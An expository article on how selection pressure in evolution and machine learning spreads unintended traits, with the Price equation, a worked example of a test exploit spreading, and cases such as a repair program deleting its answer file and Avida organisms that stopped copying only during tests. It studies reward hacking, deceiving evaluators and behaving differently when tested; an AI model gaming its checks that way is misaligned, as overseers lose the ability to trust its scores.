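# Selection pressure in machine learning and why it produces unintended optimisation

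## What selection is, and how training a machine resembles it

Selection is a process in which some variants become more common than others because of how they perform. The most familiar form is animal breeding, where a breeder who wants finer wool breeds the sheep with the finest wool, then makes the same choice among their lambs. Developers do something similar when they train a machine learning system. They score what it does, strengthen whatever scored well, and repeat this thousands or millions of times. For both the breeder and the developer, the result depends on what they measured, which may not be quite what they wanted.

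In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin described how deliberately breeders in Saxony selected their merino sheep. They put each sheep on a table and studied it as a connoisseur studies a picture. They did this three times, months apart, marking and classing the sheep each time, and then bred only from the very best.

Selection works only if the sheep differ in their wool, which biologists call variation. It also needs heredity, the resemblance between a variant and its copies or successors, so fine-woolled parents must tend to have fine-woolled lambs. A variant's fitness is how much it contributes to the next round, not how healthy it is. A sickly ram with a superb fleece has high fitness in a Saxon flock, because the people at the table decide which animals breed. Selection pressure is the degree to which a process favours variants with a given trait. The people at the table must have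 put a lot of pressure on fleece and rather little on, say, temper.

In machine learning, training changes a model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand, and they start out more or less random. The model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the model would have scored slightly better. The cycle then repeats.

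Gradient descent trains a model by adjusting its settings step by step in the direction that most reduces its error. Suppose a model with a single setting, k, predicts the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by k, and the only house in the training data has an area of 1 unit and sold for 3. With k = 2, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 3)² = 1. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2, so raising k lowers the error. The algorithm moves k against the slope by a small fraction of the slope's size, say a tenth. That takes k from 2 to 2.2 and the error from 1 to 0.64. The next step takes k to 2.36 and the error to about 0.41. A large language model has billions of settings, and the algorithm calculates a slope for each one and adjusts it in the same way.

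When there is no right answer to compare with, as in playing a game, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Evolutionary algorithms directly imitate breeding. They keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one, copy the best with random changes and discard the rest. Gradient descent resembles breeding less closely. It repeatedly makes slight changes to the settings of a single model, so each version inherits most of the previous one but has no competitors. Even so, Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derived the updates of gradient descent and of natural selection from the same equation.

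All these methods depend on a score that a computer can calculate. It can't directly calculate whether a system drives safely or is helpful, so developers use a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what they want, such as points in a game, the proportion of test questions the model gets right, or ratings from hired judges. In training, the proxy serves the same purpose as the breeder's eye in Saxony, and it usually determines fitness.

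### How the idea left biology

Darwin began with breeders because they had shown how much selection could do. In his account, nature supplies small variations, and people add them up in directions useful to themselves. Much of this selection was unplanned, and he thought the unplanned kind was more important for his argument. A man who keeps pointers breeds from his best dogs without any wish to alter the breed, but over centuries this alters it anyway. Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess each bred Leicester sheep from the same original stock for more than fifty years, with no suspicion of outside blood, and their flocks came to look like two different varieties. Neither man had intended this or could have expected it. Fantail pigeons have thirty or even forty tail feathers, where most pigeons have twelve or fourteen. Darwin doubted that anyone ever set out to make a fantail, and thought that whoever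 first chose a pigeon with a slightly larger tail had no idea what its descendants would become.

Darwin's theory therefore included unintended results from its first chapter. Natural selection works without a breeder. Limited food, predators, disease and harsh weather prevent most populations from growing as fast as they could, and the animals that do reproduce are not a random sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example, in which wolves with longer legs catch more prey, starve less often and leave more long-legged offspring, without anyone intending that result.

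Turing (1950) compared training a machine to evolution when computers were still new. He estimated that about sixty programmers might need fifty years to write, by hand, a program that could pass for a person in written conversation. He proposed a quicker way, which was to build a simple "child machine" and teach it. The first attempt was unlikely to be good, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another. In Turing's comparison, the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it, without waiting for a chance mutation.

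Besides selection among designs, Turing described a way to train a single machine that is close to what engineers now call reinforcement learning. The machine should be built so that whatever happens shortly before a punishment signal becomes unlikely to happen again, and whatever happens before a reward signal becomes more likely. He added that these definitions don't assume the machine has feelings. He had taught one child machine a few things this way, but thought his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. Developers today still work on both levels. They compare whole training runs and keep the better ones, while an algorithm adjusts the settings inside each run.

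Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and supposed that a very large number of solutions would do so. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the machine. This creates a problem that he did not spell out. A teacher can approve behaviour without knowing which of the many possible internal arrangements produced it, and those arrangements may behave differently on the next task.

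Neither Darwin nor Turing listed exactly what a process must have in order to evolve by selection. The summary that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers perhaps the most cited came from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
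2. These variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations, so fitness is heritable.

The list does not require genes or cells. Lewontin pointed out that it specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents through culture. It also does not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Lewontin concluded that anything in nature with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules before the origin of life up to whole ecosystems.

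Lewontin's best evidence for the lower end of that range came from experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group, which put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube with its building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying mistakes produced variants, and the faster copiers took over the mixture. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment, just as a model's fitness depends on its test. Lewontin was much more cautious about selection on units larger than the organism. He found plenty of theory but almost no direct confirmation, and thought it remarkable that biologists accepted the idea so widely.

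Philosophers have since found cases that Lewontin's principles handle badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of Godfrey-Smith's, in which two variants leave the same average number of offspring but the population still evolves because one reproduces twice as fast. A population can also satisfy all three principles without evolving, because selection holds several variants in balance. In 1978 Lewontin changed the wording so that offspring had to inherit traits rather than fitness. The principles are still useful as a checklist for deciding whether selection could be at work in an unfamiliar system, but calculating the amount and direction of change requires an equation.

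### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The equation came from George Price, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and at IBM before he took up evolutionary theory in London. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) introduced a mathematical treatment of "selection in general" and applied it first to genes. Price noted that it could also be used for other things. For example, if students' chances of passing a course depend on their IQ, and the course doesn't change their IQs, the formula gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enter the course and those who complete it.

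*The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), written in about 1971 and published two decades after Price's death, defines selection as any process that produces a second set of things corresponding to a first, in amounts that are non-randomly related to some property of the first. Price illustrates this with a row of flasks holding solutions of different strength, each with a beaker beside it. Someone pours a lot from the strong solutions into their beakers and a little from the weak ones. Mixing the beakers together will ordinarily give a stronger solution than mixing the original contents of the flasks would have. This counts as selection even though nothing is alive and there are no offspring. Price deliberately left preferences and decisions out of the definition, since a force of nature and a person with a plan can bring about the same transformation. He included trial-and-error learning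 among his examples of selection.

The derivation takes only a few lines. This version follows Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*. Let variant i have share qᵢ of the population before a round and share q′ᵢ after it. Its relative fitness is wᵢ = q′ᵢ / qᵢ, the factor by which its share grows. Because shares always add up to 1, the average of w over the population is exactly 1. Let zᵢ be the value of any trait that one can put a number on, and let zᵢ + Δzᵢ be the average value among the variant's successors, so that Δzᵢ measures how imperfect the copying is. The change in the population's mean is the new mean minus the old:

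Σ q′ᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Replacing q′ᵢ by qᵢwᵢ and sorting the terms gives

(Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ) + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

Write E for an average over the original population. The bracket is then E(wz) − E(z). Since E(w) = 1, that is the same as E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of the covariance of w and z. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The result is the Price equation:

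**change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)**

The first term is the change due to selection, and the second is the change due to imperfect copying, which biologists call transmission. A trait spreads by selection to the extent that it covaries with fitness. This covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit straight line in a plot of fitness against the trait. So selection acts on a trait only if the variants differ in it and those differences correlate with fitness.

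The equation is true by definition, since these steps assumed nothing about the world, and some critics hold this against it. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs to know this. His defence seems right, within limits. The equation cannot forecast what a training run will produce, because somebody has to supply the fitnesses first. But it does separate the effect of selection from everything else for any trait, including traits that nobody thought to measure while the process was running.

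A special case has a longer history. Let the trait be the score s itself, suppose that a variant's share grows in proportion to its score, so that w = s / mean s, and let copying be exact. The transmission term disappears, and the covariance of s / mean s with s is the variance of s divided by its mean:

**change in mean s = Var(s) / mean s**

Variance is never negative, so the mean score cannot fall, and it rises until all remaining variants have the same score. Harris (2026) derives this result in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* as a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

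Fisher meant something narrower, but nobody worked out what for forty years. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that the theorem covers only the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes directly, by changing how common each gene is. Fisher counted everything else as change in the environment, including interactions between genes and the pressure of a growing population. Selection always improves a species for the conditions of a moment ago, but those conditions keep changing, and Price thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall as to rise. A score that developers fix in advance does not change in this way, so the simple version of the theorem describes training better than it describes nature. It is less accurate when the score depends on beating other models or on judges whose standards drift.

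Imperfect copying can also prevent the fittest variants from winning. Harris illustrates this with a population on a landscape where height represents fitness. Members on a tall, narrow peak can lose to those on a lower, broader one, because most mutated offspring from the narrow peak land on its sides, where fitness is lower.

### Four variants and a flawed test

The equation can be applied to an invented example in which four versions of a program start with equal shares of the population. On a test, each version scores 10 points times its skill at the intended task, plus 5 points if it exploits a flaw in the test. Each version is then copied exactly, in numbers proportional to its score. The mean score is 8, so a version's relative fitness is its score divided by 8.

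| Variant | Skill | Exploits the flaw | Score | Share before | Relative fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | no | 8 | 25% | 1.00 | 25% |
| B | 0.6 | no | 6 | 25% | 0.75 | 18.75% |
| C | 0.5 | yes | 10 | 25% | 1.25 | 31.25% |
| D | 0.3 | yes | 8 | 25% | 1.00 | 25% |

After one round, the mean score has risen from 8 to 8.25, and the exploiters' share has grown from 50% to 56.25%. Mean skill, which the test was meant to improve, has fallen from 0.55 to 0.54375, so a developer watching only the mean score would mistake the change for progress.

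The covariances give the same figures without the need to follow individual shares. The scores differ from their mean by 0, −2, 2 and 0, so their variance is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2, and Fisher's theorem gives a rise in the mean score of 2 / 8 = 0.25. The exploit counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The average of fitness times exploit is (1.25 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.5625, and subtracting the average of the exploit, 0.5, leaves a covariance of 0.0625, which is the gain of 6.25 percentage points. For skill, only B and C contribute to the covariance, because the others have a fitness of 1. The covariance is negative because B, which loses share, is 0.05 above average in skill and C, which gains share, is 0.05 below. It equals (−0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × −0.05) / 4 = −0.00625, which is the fall in mean skill.

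Mean skill falls even though the test awards 10 points for skill, and splitting the covariance into two parts shows why. The points for skill alone would raise mean skill by about 0.041, but the points for the exploit lower it by about 0.047 because the two exploiters happen to be the less skilled half of the population. If the exploit had been equally common among skilled and unskilled variants, mean skill would have risen, and the exploiters would have gained even faster. The fall in skill therefore depends on the numbers in this example. The spread of the exploit is harder to avoid because the test rewards it directly.

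Repeating the round compounds the differences. A variant's share after t rounds is proportional to its score raised to the power t, so C's share grows by a factor of 1.25 relative to A's and D's each round. After ten rounds, C makes up about 82% of the population and exploiters of both kinds about 91%, while the mean score is about 9.6 and mean skill about 0.51. Eventually only C remains, and the mean score settles at 10 and mean skill at 0.5. Every remaining copy then exploits the flaw, and A, the most skilled variant, has disappeared. If someone had fixed the flaw at the start so that the test measured only skill, mean skill would have risen to about 0.61 in the first round and A would eventually have taken over.

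Exact copying is a strong assumption here. If one in nine copies of an exploiting variant lost the exploit, the transmission term would cancel the first round's selection and leave the exploiters' share at 50%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samir Okasha holds that such a population is undergoing natural selection even though it does not evolve. An exploit can therefore be under steady selection without becoming more common, and it will start to spread if the copying improves.

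### Three causes of unintended results

In the example, fitness depends on the score, and the score reflects the designers' intention only as far as they managed to write it in. A and D both earn 8 points, one by being good at the task and the other mostly by cheating, so they keep equal shares in every round, however long the process runs. Breeders were under a similar limit. Darwin observed that people can hardly select for anything that does not show on the outside, and that they rarely care what lies within. He thought this helped to explain why domestic breeds differ so much in appearance and so little in their internal parts. When a machine learning system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, researchers call it reward hacking. Harris studies a sum of the same form as the one in the example, with the deception of human evaluators in place of the exploit, and finds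 that selection increases both capability and deception.

A better score removes that cause, but selection still spreads any trait that is correlated with the score, whether or not the trait contributes to it. Suppose that C, and only C, opens every answer with the same greeting, which the test ignores. The greeting's share rises from 25% to 31.25% in the first round and eventually reaches 100%. Its covariance with fitness enters the Price equation in the same way as that of a trait that raises the score. Price gave an example with minerals. A prospector who picks out ore by the visible glint of gold, in rock where silver tends to occur alongside it, collects more silver than he would by chance, although the silver played no part in the choice. In living things, the links often arise through growth. Darwin noted that pigeons with short beaks have small feet, so a breeder who selects for beak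 length will also change the feet without meaning to.

So a trait's spread is poor evidence that anything favoured it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article notes that different rates of reproduction among variants do not show whether the variation in question caused the difference. Similarly, a trained model's odd habit may have earned reward, or may only have been present in the version that did. Changing the score will work against a habit that earned reward, but may do nothing about one that was only present. In the example, fixing the flaw would only let A take over the population, along with whatever habits A has. To remove a habit that was only present, it helps to add variation, so that the useful trait also appears without it.

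Sometimes the companion is always present, and then training cannot separate the two. Suppose that every photograph of a cow in a training set shows grass and no other photograph does. A model that detects cows and a model that detects grass will give the same answers and receive the same score. Like A and D, they have equal fitness, and further rounds on the same photographs will not separate them. Which one a developer gets depends on something other than the score, such as which is easier for the algorithm to reach from random settings. A feature like grass is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but fails in the situations that matter. The difference would appear only in photographs that show one without the other, such as a cow on a beach or a meadow with no cows, and a developer who tests the model on new photographs from the same farm will find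 neither.

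## Evolved designs that satisfied the test and missed its purpose, 1990 to 2018

Engineers have evolved designs on computers for decades, and some of the winners, like variant C in the example above, took over the population by exploiting a flaw in their test. These cases are fairly easy to follow because the score was usually a short formula and the researchers could examine the winning design at work.

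An evolutionary algorithm stores each candidate design as a string of numbers, which does the job of DNA. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a largely conventional one to design an electronic circuit. It worked like this:

1. The computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 ones and zeros, each of which specified a circuit.
2. It set up each circuit on a real chip, tested it for five seconds and gave it a score.
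3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation.
4. It chose parents for the other 49 places, favouring high scorers, so that the best string could expect twice as many offspring as one in the middle of the ranking.
5. It usually recombined the parents, by cutting two strings at the same point and joining the front of one to the back of the other.
6. It flipped a few digits of each new string at random, 2.7 on average, and went back to step 2 with the new population.

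Five thousand generations took two to three weeks. The engineer's purpose enters this procedure only at step 2, through the scoring rule, which researchers call the fitness function.

### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims, who worked in computer graphics, published a set of virtual creatures that could swim, walk and jump. Their bodies were jointed blocks, and a small network of calculations controlled the force at each joint. An algorithm evolved the body and the network together.

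*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes how the first attempts to evolve walking went wrong. Sims scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures that evolved were tall and rigid and simply fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

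Sims wanted creatures that propelled themselves, but his score measured only how fast they travelled, so tall creatures could score well by falling over. A tall body starts with stored energy, which a fall converts into movement. When a rigid pole topples about its foot, its centre moves sideways by half its height, so a pole twice as tall travels twice as far without bending a joint. To stop creatures from scoring this way, Sims first ran the simulation without friction or muscle force until the creature's centre of mass had stopped sinking, and only then began measuring its movement. Creatures that crawled, hopped and walked evolved afterwards.

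Sims's swimmers and jumpers exploited faults in the simulated physics. The simulator calculated movement in small time steps, and its errors built up when something moved fast, so some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts and shoot through the water. Others knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. The score was reasonable in both cases, but the simulator was faulty, and Sims fixed it.

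Changing the score can also create a new way to satisfy it without achieving its purpose. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jumped, and first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the winner was a motionless tower. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, and the winners were long thin poles with a heavy head. Instead of jumping, they kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air. Scoring the lowest point of the body at each moment would have ruled this out, since a creature that turns over still has some part near the ground. The scores looked like a great success, so Krcah could discover the problem only by watching the creatures.

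### A repair that deleted the answers

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs. It takes a program and a set of tests from the user, makes altered copies of the program, and favours those that pass more tests. It could produce useful repairs. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), its developers Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues look back on it mainly as proof that a machine can repair non-trivial bugs.

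Automated program repair also produced some very bad repairs, which Weimer (2013) listed in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. In the best-known case, each test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. One evolved program deleted that file and output nothing, and it passed because the test had no answers to compare with.

Lehman and colleagues report that many programs with perfect scores suddenly appeared after several generations. On inspection, the programs were still plainly broken. One of them had deleted the answers when it ran, and from then on its rivals got perfect scores too. The exploit in the four-variant example, by contrast, helped only the variants that had it. If every program has the same score, the variance in the Price equation is zero and selection stops, which in this case left a population of broken programs.

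The test was meant to find out whether the output was correct, but it checked only whether two files agreed, and the program could tamper with both. Other GenProg repairs met weak tests more directly:

| What the tests checked | What evolved | What the tests left out |
|---|---|---|
| A web server could do five things, such as deliver a page, and no longer had a security hole | The server lost the whole function that contained the hole | Whether that function still worked |
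| A sorting program's output was in order | The program always returned an empty list | Whether the output contained the input |
| A program stayed within a limit on processor time | The program slept forever | Whether it ever finished |

A sixth test was enough to get a good repair of the web server. Lehman and colleagues report that in all the GenProg cases they describe, researchers eventually got working programs by changing the score or prohibiting certain behaviour. Weimer also suggested checking in advance whether a program that is empty, runs forever or always crashes could pass any of the tests.

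### Circuits that depended on their surroundings

Thompson's circuit had to tell two tones apart. He used a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire, and gave the algorithm a 100-cell corner of it. The input was an electrical wave that switched on and off either 1,000 or 10,000 times a second. The output was supposed to be a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock, or with a capacitor and a resistor. Thompson provided none of these, and many people thought the task impossible. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves it had to measure.

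For each circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was essentially the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. Thompson had already added a small correction to remove one exploit, because without it circuits that passed the input straight through earned a little credit and the population got stuck there.

By about generation 4,100 the best circuit had no visible fault. Thompson then froze its cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet freezing one of them badly damaged the circuit's performance. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. A designer thinking in terms of logic gates would not have planned to use these effects.

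A circuit like this may depend on the particular piece of silicon it evolved on. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%. Another member of the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He also warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. The output became unsteady at 43 °C and at 23.5 °C, but it was perfect across the ten-degree range in which the circuit had evolved. Lehman and colleagues say the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, which is a stricter limit than Thompson reported.

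The test used one corner of one chip in a mild room, but somebody might want to use the design on other chips and in other rooms. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would score badly. This would add the missing variation, as photographs of cows on beaches would for the model that detects grass. In 1996 it was still a plan, and he was not certain it would work.

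The radio came from a similar laboratory. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave on its own, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The circuit had to oscillate at 25,000 cycles a second without capacitors. In preliminary trials Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, but random circuits almost never oscillate, so selection had no better circuits to favour. He therefore gave credit for any strong output, even noise, and added credit for being near the target frequency and holding it steady over a two-millisecond sample.

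Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency, but some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They were apparently amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The board's metal tracks served as an aerial, and the signals stayed steady just long enough to earn a good score. Layzell wanted the circuit to generate the signal itself, but the score depended only on the signal at the output.

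Layzell had foreseen that circuits might pick up the hum of British mains electricity, which is 50 cycles a second, so he gave no credit for frequencies below 60. He had not anticipated signals from the computers, and Bird and Layzell do not report changing the score to exclude the radios. They were pleased with the radios as examples of a machine acquiring a sense that nobody had designed. Other circuits depended on the oscilloscope that was measuring them, or stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, gives the remedy as restricting what evolution may use, which makes circuits more robust but gives up the unusual designs that were the reason for using evolution.

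### What a collection of stories can show

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for stories to their field's mailing lists, received 90 and chose 32. The researchers behind each chosen story became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. They range from an Atari player that collected points through a bug to self-copying programs that stopped copying during tests. There is further evidence for a few of the stories. Sims shows film of his creatures' "bloopers" in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, and Thompson published his circuit in detail.

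These stories are good evidence that the effect happens in quite different systems, though one well-documented case would be enough to show that it happens at all. They also describe how each exploit worked and often what stopped it, which a count of cases would not.

These anecdotes can't show how often evolved designs satisfy a test but miss its purpose. Contributors to the collection by Lehman and colleagues sent in what they remembered as surprising, the organisers picked what they called the "greatest hits", and nobody counted the experiments that went to plan. Even Bird and Layzell, who counted their successful runs, do not say how many produced a radio. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to measure how common surprises are, yet they also conclude from the anecdotes that surprises are common. That may be true, but a collection made this way would look much the same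 if surprises were rare. Surprises may also be underreported, since scientific papers usually describe the final version of an experiment and leave out the scoring rules that failed.

The collection also lists some surprising results as valid solutions. One six-legged robot had to walk without its feet touching the ground, which the researchers thought impossible, and it turned over and walked on its elbows. The collection puts both this result and Thompson's circuit in that category.

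Researchers later counted such failures in program repair by running the repaired programs on a second set of tests that the search had not used. For programs that already passed most of their original tests, the repairs were as likely to break tests in the second set as to fix them, and novice programmers' repairs were no better.

### Whether these are ordinary bugs

Weimer's comment on the deleted file was "Garbage In, Garbage Out", the programmers' saying that a bad input gives a bad result. On this view, the problem comes from a careless test or a faulty simulator, not from anything special about evolution, and the cure is to write a better test or simulator. This explanation fits the GenProg cases and Sims's flying jumpers well. Each had a definite fault that a careful colleague might have spotted, and the trouble stopped once someone fixed it.

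It does not fit Thompson's circuit. The circuit did not use the chip's logic gates as their designers intended, but the formula measured the difference between the two tones, and the circuit did tell them apart. There was no faulty line to correct. The circuit relied on conditions that happened to stay the same throughout the run, and Thompson had deliberately left evolution free to use whatever physics it could. Sims's falling towers did not result from faulty code either, since they obeyed the simulated gravity correctly.

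No one can test a design on every chip and at every temperature where it might be used, so every test differs from its purpose in some way. A defender could still call testing on a single chip a bug, but by that definition every test has bugs, and the explanation no longer shows how to prevent such failures.

Even when a simulator has a real bug, selection affects how much the bug matters. Robert Feldt, a software engineer, found this in 1997 when he evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing. A sensible controller would probably never have triggered the fault, but an evolutionary search needs to trigger it only once because it multiplies whatever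 scores well. Feldt later proposed using evolution to find bugs in software.

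## Programs that copy themselves and mutate, 1991 to 2026

Sims, Thompson and Feldt each wrote a scoring rule, and their software copied whatever scored well. A few researchers have instead let molecules and computer programs multiply without a scoring rule, to see what selection favours.

The earliest of these experiments used the test-tube RNA that Lewontin later cited. *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967) started with the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria. Inside a cell, this RNA has to carry instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. In the tube it did not need them, because the experimenters supplied the enzyme. They let the RNA multiply for 20 minutes, moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and did this 74 times, cutting the time in each tube to 5 minutes as they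 went to keep favouring the molecules that were copied fastest.

A short strand takes less time to copy than a long one, so the experimenters expected the RNA to shrink, and it did. After the fourth transfer it could no longer produce viruses. By the 74th it had lost 83% of its length and produced new strands 15 times as fast as the original. A factor of about 6 came from its shortness, since each new strand needed only 17% of the material. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from faster assembly, and Mills and colleagues suggest that the RNA had also come to work better with the enzyme. The RNA could not shrink indefinitely, because the enzyme copies only strands with the features it recognises.

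The experimenters influenced which strands did well without grading them. They supplied the enzyme, which made the virus's instructions useless, and shortened the growing time, which made speed more important.

### Tierra and its parasites

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, also wanted computer programs to evolve without a score. He objected in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that organisms bred for a researcher's score "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". He built Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions, and put a single program into its memory.

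This ancestor was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. It found the marker patterns at its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, and reserved a block of memory of that size. It then copied itself into the block one instruction at a time, released the copy as a separate program, and started again.

Tierra gave each program a little processor time in turn. By design, it also flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor contained an error. When programs filled 80% of the memory, a routine that Ray called the reaper began to remove them. It generally removed the oldest first, but programs that made errors moved up the queue.

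Only the program that owned a block of memory could write to it, but any program could run the code inside it. This made parasites possible, and Ray traced how a single flipped bit could produce one. A change in instruction 42 turns a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for its end. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those. Its offspring lack the copying code, but when they search for it they may find a neighbour's and run that instead.

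Parasites reproduced faster than their hosts because they had less to copy. When they became too common, many had no host close enough to use, so they made errors and the reaper removed them. The hosts then recovered and the cycle began again.

Defences against the parasites evolved too. Programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasites and dominated the memory for long periods, until parasites of 51 instructions got past the resistance. Ray called some programs of 80 instructions hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the parasite's processor copied the hyper-parasite.

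Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left the memory full of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only beside a similar program, because each used the end of its neighbour's code to get back to its own beginning. Finally, cheaters of 27 instructions appeared between these neighbours and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other. The sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

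Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray switched off mutation and started a memory with host programs of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same starting mixture, 16 lengths, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a program from the end of a much longer run that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, which reduced the time it spent checking whether it had finished. Human programmers use the same technique.

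Ray had not planned any of this, including the parasitism, but he did control one important pressure. By changing how processor time was shared out, he could make selection favour short or long programs without scoring any of them. Short programs had the advantage if every program got the same amount of time. If he gave long programs enough extra time, they grew, and in one run they passed 23,000 instructions.

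### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Avida is a similar system that also starts from a hand-written ancestor, but it adds a reward. A program that performs certain calculations on the numbers it receives gets extra processor time, so it can copy itself faster. Researchers call these programs digital organisms.

Charles Ofria, of Michigan State University, wanted to know how such organisms cope with a high mutation rate. They can become robust, so that fewer mutations harm them. But his organisms were also evolving to perform more calculations and copy themselves faster. He could not easily separate these changes from increased robustness, so he tried to prevent any increase in copying speed. Lehman and colleagues include the story in their collection.

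After each mutation, Ofria's system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents and left the rest in the population. This rule should have kept copying speeds from rising, and at first it did, but then they began to climb.

Ofria eventually found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved code that stopped copying when it received those numbers. The test recorded no copying, so the system let them stay, and back in the normal environment they copied themselves faster than their parents.

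He changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but speeds still rose. The organisms began performing the rewarded calculations only some of the time, depending on the random inputs. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test. Since the system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, a mutant that passed could leave exact copies that were never tested.

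Ofria finally solved the problem when he stopped relying on a separate test. He tracked copying rates along each family line and, while the population was running, deleted any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Ofria had meant to select against fast copying, but his first test selected against it only on certain inputs. An organism could pass by copying slowly everywhere or only in the test, and one that was slow only in the test could still multiply quickly elsewhere. In terms of the Price equation, stopping on the test inputs had a positive covariance with fitness. This is enough to explain why the trait spread, without assuming that any organism had a goal or understood that it was in a test.

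### Why slower copiers can win

In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Claus Wilke, Ofria and three colleagues measured the effect of robustness directly. They raised two populations from each of 40 ancestors under the same conditions, except that one mutated four times as often as the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common organism from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high-mutation population. The researchers then made the two organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower copier won once the mutation rate was high enough.

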